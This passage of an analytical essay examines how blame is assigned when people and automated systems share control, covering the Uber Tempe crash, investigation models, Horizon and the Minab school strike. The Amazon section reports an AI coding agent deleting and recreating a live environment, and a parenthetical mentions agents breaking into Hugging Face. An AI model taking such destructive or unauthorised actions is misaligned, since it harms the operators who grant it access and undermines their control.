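Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to intervene, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether. By then braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

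Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she looked toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The board concluded that she had put her phone there. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

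The board found as much to criticize at Uber. The company's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no background in safety management. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely watched it. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person inside.

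The board included all of these factors in its conclusion but did not weigh them equally. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency, all of which the board traced to an "inadequate safety culture". Further contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

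### Following the chain

The order of the board's conclusion reflects an old view of accidents as a chain of events leading back to a root cause. In the domino model that Herbert Heinrich proposed in 1931, removing one domino stops the rest from falling. An investigator using this approach starts with the harm and keeps asking why until she reaches something that somebody can fix.

The Tempe crash can be traced back through two chains of causes, both true, that end with different people. The car hit Herzberg because nobody braked, and nobody braked because Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was looking down at her phone. In the other chain, the car did not brake because its software had not predicted Herzberg's path. The software had not predicted her path because it kept discarding her earlier positions, and it discarded them because an engineer had designed it that way.

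The usual test of a cause is whether the accident would have happened without it, but that does not help to choose between the possible causes here. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. But the Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research center got broadly similar results on a test track with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle.

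More elaborate versions of the chain allow for several causes at once. *Fault tree analysis*, which dates from the early 1960s, puts the accident at the top of a diagram, with its causes branching out below. An "and" gate joins causes that were all necessary, and an "or" gate joins causes that were each sufficient. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues drew a tree for the Tempe crash with three main branches: Herzberg crossed at an unsuitable place, the emergency braking was disabled and Vasquez intervened too late. Every gate in the tree is an "and", so the diagram gives no reason to single out one branch as the root cause.

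Investigators still have to decide where to stop looking for causes, and it is easy to stop at a person's mistake. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2017) calls this the old view of human error. In the new view, which Dekker says is itself about 50 years old, investigators start from the error and ask how people's tools, tasks and workplace made it likely. The NTSB seems to hold both views. Soon after finishing the Tempe report, it told the Senate that the large majority of road deaths "can be directly linked to human error". But the report describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely once it has worked well for a long time. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

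### Defenses with holes in them

In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason developed the "Swiss cheese" model, which gave investigators a way to look for causes beyond the operator's actions. In this model, an organization has several layers of defense against an accident. Each layer has holes, and harm occurs when the holes happen to line up. Some holes are *active failures*, such as a driver looking away. Others are *latent conditions*, which people far from the scene create through decisions about design, staffing or budgets. These conditions may do no harm for years.

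Much of the board's analysis of Uber follows this pattern, although the report does not mention Reason. Volvo's emergency braking was one layer, but Uber turned it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's own emergency braking was another, but engineers limited it to avoid false alarms. A second person in the car could have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away. Uber removed that person after giving operators a tablet that simplified note-taking, and having one operator per car also let it put more cars on the road. Regular checks of the video might have caught Vasquez earlier, but Uber made few, usually after somebody had reported a violation.

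Each of these decisions had a reason, and any one of them might have been safe if the other layers had been sound. On this model, the most important cause at Tempe is that Uber removed one layer after another without making it anyone's main job to notice how few were left. Vasquez's inattention was the last failure, and a fairly predictable one, since she was alone at night supervising a machine that nearly always worked.

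Uber's later changes support this analysis. Before resuming testing nine months later, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in the car, removed the one-second delay and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. None of these changes required a better operator than Vasquez. Uber had employed 254 operators in Tempe, and dismissing Vasquez alone would have left the others with the same car and task.

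The best-known method based on the Swiss cheese model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, sorts failures into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organization. Stanton and colleagues point out that the original version omits government, so an investigator who used it would leave out Arizona's role. The model can also mislead by showing the layers as separate slices, because changing one layer often weakens another. When Uber removed the second person, Vasquez took over the note-taking, which gave the only remaining observer an official reason to look away from the road.

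### Failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, 2004), each level of a system sets limits on the level below and needs feedback about whether those limits are holding. An accident happens when the limits are missing or nobody enforces them, or when the feedback is late or wrong. This can happen even if every part works as designed. The model fits the Tempe crash well, because Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

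Investigators apply STAMP to an accident using a method called CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory). The investigator diagrams the whole control structure, from the machine up to the regulator. At each level she asks what the people in charge were supposed to prevent, what they did, and what they believed about the situation at the time. She then looks for the information that would have corrected any false beliefs.

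In the Tempe crash, Vasquez was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when it detected one. The alarm came a second later, a fifth of a second before impact. She had also learned from earlier trips that the car could handle the route.

Vasquez's supervisors were supposed to keep operators off their phones. They could use the cameras to see what operators were doing, and even their occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. But nobody seems to have concluded that phone use was common enough to require regular checks, and the board found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's video.

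Uber's managers were supposed to make sure testing was safe on the roads they chose. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the board that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorized dummies. So the company prepared its operators for a hazard that its software did not account for. Hindsight bias makes most accidents look foreseeable, but this criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because Uber designed the training before the crash.

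Uber was subject to very little outside control. Arizona did not ask the company how it supervised operators or when its cars would brake, so the state had nothing to evaluate. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or grade them. By the time of the board's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62.

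In the CAST analysis, the main cause is therefore missing feedback, which occurred at every level. The board's recommendations fit this analysis much better than its statement of probable cause does. Two of the six went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor-vehicle officials and one to Uber. The statement of probable cause does not mention NHTSA, even though the board evidently thought the agency's policies needed to change. Pennsylvania officials told the board that the crash had significantly influenced the state's new testing guidance. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements by the time the board reported, 20 months after Herzberg's death.

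A wide search for causes also has drawbacks. Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods, including CAST, to the crash to find the best one for a proposed British road-accident investigator. They found CAST slow and demanding, and preferred AcciMap, a chart that links decisions at every level from equipment to international standards. Their chart has 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, and they derived 21 possible recommendations from it. But such a chart does not rank its contents, which here include both watching television at the wheel and the lack of an international standard for testing automated cars.

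Their preference for AcciMap also deserves some caution. The researchers scored the practical criteria themselves and took other criteria from Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer whose theory AcciMap is based on. They acknowledge this connection, and that there is little evidence on whether two analysts would draw the same chart. They searched for causes at every level but relied on news stories and a preliminary report, which led them to describe the road as unlit. The board later established that five of the six nearby streetlights had been on and had lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her.

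### What investigators look for

The accident model that investigators learn can strongly influence which causes they find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared the accident models behind eight investigation manuals, the range of factors each manual covered and the steps it prescribed. They classified all eight models as complex linear, meaning that several causes combine but still lead in sequence to the accident. This group includes Reason's layers but not Leveson's model. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organization and information.

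Researchers have concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions it began with. Those causes become a list of specific problems to fix, so the assumptions also shape the repairs. An investigator whose manual covers only causes within the company will recommend better training or supervision, but no changes by the government.

The study examined manuals, which are weaker evidence than actual investigations because experienced investigators may ignore a manual or go beyond it. The title also slightly overstates the case. All three models of the Tempe crash use the same log, video and interviews, and Vasquez was looking away from the road whichever model is used. The choice of model mainly affects which facts count as causes, but over time it also affects which facts people collect. Stanton and colleagues note that most data on road collisions concern drivers, vehicles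 and roads, so a researcher later studying the influence of regulators would have little data.

People do not necessarily correct a bad model after an accident. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that they tend to explain the accident in a way that fits the theory they already hold. Organizations also keep the methods they know. Sweden's nuclear industry had used one method since the 1990s when its regulator commissioned *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey of the alternatives. According to a bulletin from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, investigators also rarely recognize their models explicitly. An investigator can partly remedy this last problem with little effort, by naming the model in the report and checking whether a second one would have changed the recommendations.

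### The operator and the company

Arizona's criminal investigation addressed a narrower question than the board's and covered fewer people. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Sullivan Polk, who was handling the case for a neighboring county, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). The board published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

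Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction could be reduced to a misdemeanor.

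Vasquez's lawyers had argued that Uber should share the blame. They said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used for work, while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Fox News, *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*, 2023). But she had told the board's investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed no such use. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided which account was right. If the lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but a tool that Uber gave her for work was part of the reason.

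The board and the criminal authorities were less separate than Annex 13 would require in an air crash. Tempe police obtained the streaming records that the board relied on, and the board's investigators attended the police test of how far away a driver could see a pedestrian. Sharing evidence saved effort and was not improper, but it meant that Vasquez was giving safety investigators an account of her conduct while the police were deciding whether she had committed a crime. People in that position have good reason to be careful about what they say, and the aviation rules try to solve that problem.

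The board's findings about Vasquez are surprisingly close to the prosecution's case, although only the prosecution was supposed to assign blame. Both start with her, and a reader who sees only the first sentence of the board's statement of probable cause could easily take it for a verdict.

They differ most over Uber. The board identified the company's failures in detail, but it cannot punish anyone, and Herzberg's family could not have used its report in a suit for damages. The family settled with Uber, so no civil court ruled on the company's conduct. The prosecutor had already declined to bring charges. In Bovens's terms, the forum that questioned Uber most thoroughly had the least power to impose consequences. Uber did face some consequences in Arizona. The governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, long before anyone had a full account of what the company had done wrong,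 and Uber closed its operations there.

### Just culture

System-level explanations face the same objection as narrative responsibility: they may excuse everyone. If Vasquez's distraction was a typical effect of automation, and Uber's managers were responding to competition in a state that did not scrutinize them, then everyone's conduct starts to look like the result of someone else's. But Vasquez had a choice. Uber had told her not to use a phone while driving, and her show was streaming before the car reached the public road.

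Investigators can explain conduct without excusing it. Knowing why operators stop paying attention helps a company design a better test program, whatever anyone decides about Vasquez. But organizations also have to decide how to treat the person involved. Many, especially in aviation and health care, have adopted *just culture*, a policy that protects people who report honest errors and reserves sanctions for reckless or deliberate conduct. European aviation law has included a version since 2014. It protects front-line staff whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but not those who were grossly negligent or willfully broke the rules.

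Just culture is supposed to encourage reporting without giving up discipline. If a company punishes every error, its staff will hide errors, and managers will lose the information they need to prevent accidents. A company that punishes nothing will lose the trust of staff who follow the rules, and will have no answer for the victims. Just culture depends on staff knowing in advance which conduct will be punished, because a pilot who can't predict how her employer will treat an honest report has good reason not to make one.

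Reason popularized a useful test for finding the boundary, which is to ask whether a colleague with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will achieve little. The test is hard to apply to Vasquez. Uber caught 18 other operators using phones even though it was barely checking, so the habit may have been common. But streaming a show for the whole trip goes further than glancing at a message, and many colleagues would presumably not have done it. If the board was right about what she was watching, most versions of just culture would allow a sanction. They would also require Uber to fix the conditions that made inattention likely, and sanctioning her would not meet that requirement.

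This answers the objection well for operators but less completely for managers, because just-culture policies mostly concern front-line staff, and the employer usually decides whose conduct was unacceptable. Uber classed phone use at the wheel as a critical infraction, punished by dismissal, but had no comparable rule for a manager who took the second person out of the car without properly assessing the risk. The same test could apply to that manager, by asking whether a competent person in the same job, knowing how badly people monitor reliable machines, would have made the same decision. Somebody outside the company would probably have to apply it, since the managers who write the policy are among the people who would be judged under it.

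## Who gets blamed when people and machines act together?

Many people contributed to the Tempe crash, but a court convicted only Rafaela Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with that crash, though Elish developed her idea from older accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can end up protecting the machine, by taking the moral and legal responsibility for a failure of the whole system while people go on regarding the technology as sound.

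This happens because control shifts to machines faster than responsibility does. Designers hand more and more of the work to the machine, usually because it makes fewer mistakes, and keep a person on hand for emergencies. That person gets less practice and finds it harder to pay attention, so she is at her worst when she has to take over. But the rules still treat her as in charge. For decades, American aviation regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Similarly, certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot gets that time and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

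### The operators and the pilots

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened, both as designed, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Some of the backup pipes were useless because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

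The operators had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, so they inferred it from a different tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded that the system had too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps that were still running, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated found problems throughout the plant and its management, and recommended much more attention to how people and machines work together. It also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

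Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so it disconnected, leaving two relatively inexperienced pilots in control. The plane also switched to a mode with no automatic protection against stalling. One pilot pulled back on his stick, which is the wrong response to a stall, while the other at times pushed forward. The two sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

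The warning system made the pilots' confusion worse. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. French investigators described a combination of causes that included the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and reactions. Elish found that American headlines focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

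Elish chose these accidents because they illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often moral crumple zones occur. To find that out, a researcher would have to sample accidents without knowing who was blamed, then judge how much control each operator had. Judging control is the harder step, because a moral crumple zone requires misplaced blame. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and Vasquez had full control over whether she watched the road, though little over the software. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

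Elish herself offers a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed a sequence of commands too quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while the screen showed that none had been delivered. Press coverage blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer, so nobody judged the technicians hastily. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain.

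Her evidence is mostly about the American press, and she says that legal liability is outside her scope. The difference between press blame and legal liability matters for Flight 447. The regulation she quotes is American, and the defendants in France were two companies, Airbus and Air France. They stood trial for manslaughter in Paris in 2022. The court acquitted them in 2023, and the case then went to appeal. The pilots may have taken most of the blame in the headlines, but prosecutors had to charge someone else because the pilots were dead.

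### Blame in the laboratory

Experimenters can change who made the mistake while keeping the crash the same, which isn't possible when studying real accidents. The psychologist Edmond Awad and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, released as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and each could be a person or a machine, giving four combinations. Participants then said how much blame each driver deserved. A second study compared cars that had one human and one machine driver with an ordinary car and a fully autonomous one.

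The researchers also varied the type of mistake. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was doing well until the second driver took over and caused the crash. Participants blamed the second driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, so both were at fault. When both drivers were human, or both were machines, participants blamed them about equally. When one was human and the other a machine, participants consistently blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash was a missed intervention. Awad and colleagues warned that the public may underreact to faulty automation, and that juries could therefore set safety standards for shared-control cars too low.

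Later results are mixed. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that participants clearly tended to blame the machine more than the human, regardless of the type of accident or which of them was the main driver. It also reports that a human backup was blamed more than a machine backup. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado varied how hard the driving conditions were. Participants took the difficulty into account but still blamed automated cars more than human drivers, even in conditions that are harder for a machine.

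Franklin and colleagues' finding is compatible with Awad's because they compared a car driven by a machine with a car driven by a person, while Awad's missed interventions involved a person and a machine sharing control of one car. People may hold machines to a higher standard in general and still blame the human when control is shared. But the 2021 paper on human biases also concerns shared control, so it directly contradicts Awad's result. The safest conclusion is that the public has no fixed tendency to favor people or machines, and that small changes in the scenario can reverse the result.

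Even consistent findings would be weak evidence of how institutions assign blame. Participants in these studies learn exactly who made which mistake, while the parties to a real case spend years disputing it. Participants can divide blame in any proportion, but a prosecutor has to charge particular people with particular crimes. They can also blame the machine, which no court can fine or imprison. They face no consequences for being wrong, unlike a company that may lose a lawsuit or a regulator that approved the product. Jurors are the closest real equivalent, but no jury ever ruled on the Tempe crash. The experiments are better evidence of how the public will react to the first news reports, and that reaction may influence what prosecutors and companies do.

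### The Post Office and its computer

The worst known case of institutions blaming people for a machine's errors involved Horizon, an accounting system that did not use artificial intelligence. The British Post Office began installing the system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in branches across the country in 1999. Subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, ran these branches under contract. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the till held less, the system displayed a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay it.

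Some of these shortfalls did not exist. One bug came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 cash delivery. She pressed the button again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which left her apparently £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, although the Post Office denied this for years. Subpostmasters could not formally dispute a figure on the system. They had to accept it before they could start the next accounting period, and then ring a helpline. Many later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having problems.

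The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. The Post Office treated almost any shortfall as proof of one of these, or of theft. Many subpostmasters used their savings or borrowed from relatives to cover money they had never lost. Others could not pay and needed to open the next morning, so they signed off accounts they knew were wrong, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. The Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers, and like anyone in England it could bring a private prosecution, so no outside prosecutor had to review the evidence first.

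The law of evidence also made Horizon's records hard to challenge. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, as Horizon was reaching the branches. Courts in England and Wales then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. This presumption sensibly saves time when nobody doubts the computer, but a subpostmaster who did doubt it needed Horizon's error logs. Those belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, and it was hard for her to request records of a bug she didn't know about.

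Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010. A Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system, and the jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that the engineer had known about bugs and failed to disclose them to the courts. The Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting subpostmasters by 2015, but it kept defending the system.

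The courts began to correct this after Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, led a group of 555 subpostmasters in suing the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust", and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed in its duty to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In 2024, after a television drama made the case famous, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

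Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It covered the harm to the victims and their compensation. He put the number of people convicted on Horizon evidence at about 1,000, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also found that a number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the system could make errors. Yet in practice, he wrote, the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

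Horizon is a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than either of Elish's main cases. The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps, but many subpostmasters had done nothing wrong, and often there was no loss. The case also complicates her explanation of the Therac-25. She expects operators to take the blame in the rush after a highly publicized accident, and thinks slow discovery protects them. The Horizon convictions accumulated over more than a decade with very little publicity, and the lack of publicity hurt the subpostmasters because each believed she was the only one. Delay seems to help operators only if somebody uses the time to compare their cases.

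### Answering for the system's decisions

Prosecutions are rare, but many workers now answer for automated decisions in smaller ways every day. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers whose jobs involved AI or other automated decision systems. Six were doctors, five worked in banking or lending, and five had jobs ranging from crew member at a chain to marketing manager. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system.

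The doctors used systems that flagged possible problems on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, but they still made the decision themselves. The bankers' software approved or refused each loan, and they had to explain the result to the customer, often without knowing the reason. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. Another had seen the system approve one friend's loan and refuse another's, though their circumstances were very similar, and he could only apologize. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, which the system had no good way to take into account.

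Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record". They call the underlying condition an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the machine makes the decision but the person still has to answer for it. In Bovens's terms, the customer is a small forum and the worker is the actor, but the worker can neither explain the decision nor change it. The bank has in effect placed an employee between the customer and the people who chose the system.

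The third group shows how a person can gradually stop making decisions while formally remaining in charge. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the software's recommendation, and that only those who disagreed with it had to justify their choice to the others. If he follows a bad recommendation, he has at least done what everyone expected, but if he overrides the software and is wrong, the mistake is entirely his. A company that wants its staff to catch errors should probably require them to justify agreeing with the software instead, or at least ask for reasons in both cases.

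These interviews do not establish how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, and only the five finance workers had to defend the system's decisions to customers. Each type of role also came from a single field, so some of the difference between the doctors and the bankers may come from their fields rather than their roles. A doctor's professional standing, for example, would help her resist a computer at any stage of the process. None of the 16 accounts concerns a serious accident. They document the condition that could produce a moral crumple zone, but not how often it does.

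### "User error" at Amazon

A company can assign blame to its own staff by how it categorizes an incident. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing Amazon employees, that part of the company's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system, and the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption affected a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China.

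Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But the comparison with a manual action establishes only that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. It doesn't establish whether a competent engineer would have done so, which bears on whether the agent's judgment was also a cause. The access controls and the decision to delete were both necessary for the outage. Amazon, which sells the agent that made the decision, named only the access controls as the cause.

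"User" is also a slightly odd word here because it suggests a customer who misused a product. This user was an Amazon employee, working with Amazon's agent under permissions that Amazon's systems had granted. Blaming either the user or the AI still places the fault within Amazon. The choice mattered mainly to Kiro's potential customers, who might worry more about an unreliable agent than a careless engineer. (The word "rogue" caused a comparable argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.) Amazon's new review requirement applies to every engineer, which suggests that the company saw more than one person's mistake to correct.

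### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The building was part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door until a fence separated them over a decade ago, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Munitions experts matched images of missile fragments to the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to operate in this conflict, according to a legal analysis in Just Security.

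Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Associated Press reports that the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave 156 dead, including 120 children. Among early American reports, Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media soon settled on 168. A July CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), attributes to state media a toll of 168 children plus 14 adults, which accounts for the highest figure, 182. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on identified people, and it suggests that 168 children is too high.

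There were obvious reasons to suspect AI. American forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that used Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic had just quarreled publicly with the Pentagon about military uses of its models. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment when *The Philadelphia Inquirer* asked about AI's role.

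Unnamed officials soon offered a different explanation, telling The New York Times that investigators had considered AI but that the error was probably an ordinary human one (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). Albergotti (2026) gave the fullest version of this argument a week later in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, but the Minab base was a fixed site, probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images and public information about the school. A simple internet search might have prevented the strike, so on this view more AI would have helped.

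The argument is plausible, but its support is weaker than the headline suggests. Albergotti does not name his sources on the cause of the strike. He names one expert, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, but quotes him only on the balance between people and machines and the risk of relying too much on the machines. Reports also disagree on what the AI did. *The New York Times* says Claude does not directly create targets, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

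Most accounts agree on a failure that fits neither category well. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no connection to the official target database, so the correction didn't reach everyone else. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times afterward without correcting the entry. An unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a similar account. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven passed the old entry along more quickly than a person would have or played no part.

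Blaming "humans" is also very broad. In Albergotti's account, the word covers the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists, which is an almost pure case of the problem of many hands. CNN's anonymous sources made a narrower claim. According to Cohen, they said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence was badly out of date, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. If that is true, a forum can ask who dismissed the warnings and when, without settling whether people or machines were to blame in general.

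Most of the people who speak on the record know the system but not what happened in the strike. Shanahan told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that the list of protected sites was known to be out of date and that staff cuts had stopped updates to it. The office shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to *The Intercept* (2026). Those who claim to know what happened on February 28 have stayed anonymous. Their accounts may well be right, and several outlets report similar things, but some of these sources work for organizations that would share the blame, and an outsider cannot tell which sources do.

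In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the fault lies in the process by which the military selects and checks targets, with or without AI, rather than in a human or a machine. She cites research that found incorrect identification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. It is hard to hold anyone legally accountable for such a process, because war crimes require willful conduct and neither international nor American law gives the victims of an accident a right to compensation. An institution can therefore apologize for a "tragic mistake" without anyone being held accountable for it.

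The military may not even know when AI has been involved. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, a senior official said machine learning had helped find the targets for that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no sign AI had been used, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had meant. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. If the records from Minab are similar, the dispute over AI's role there may never be settled.

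The official inquiry has not yet settled anything publicly. Reuters first reported on March 5 that an initial military investigation had found American forces probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon then assigned a general from outside Central Command to investigate independently. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. CNN's sources said leaders had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An unnamed official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and attributed the delay to failures going back years.

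Congress has tried to force the report out. In June, a Senate defense bill proposed withholding much of the defense secretary's travel money until he handed over the findings, WOKV reported. In a July letter, Democratic senators demanded the full investigation and a public version within a week (U.S. Senate, 2026). In another letter, senators asked why reviewers had kept revalidating the school as a target after an analyst raised concerns (U.S. Senate, 2026). President Trump said that month he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. As of November 26, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, O'Connor reported. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

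### Where the blame settles

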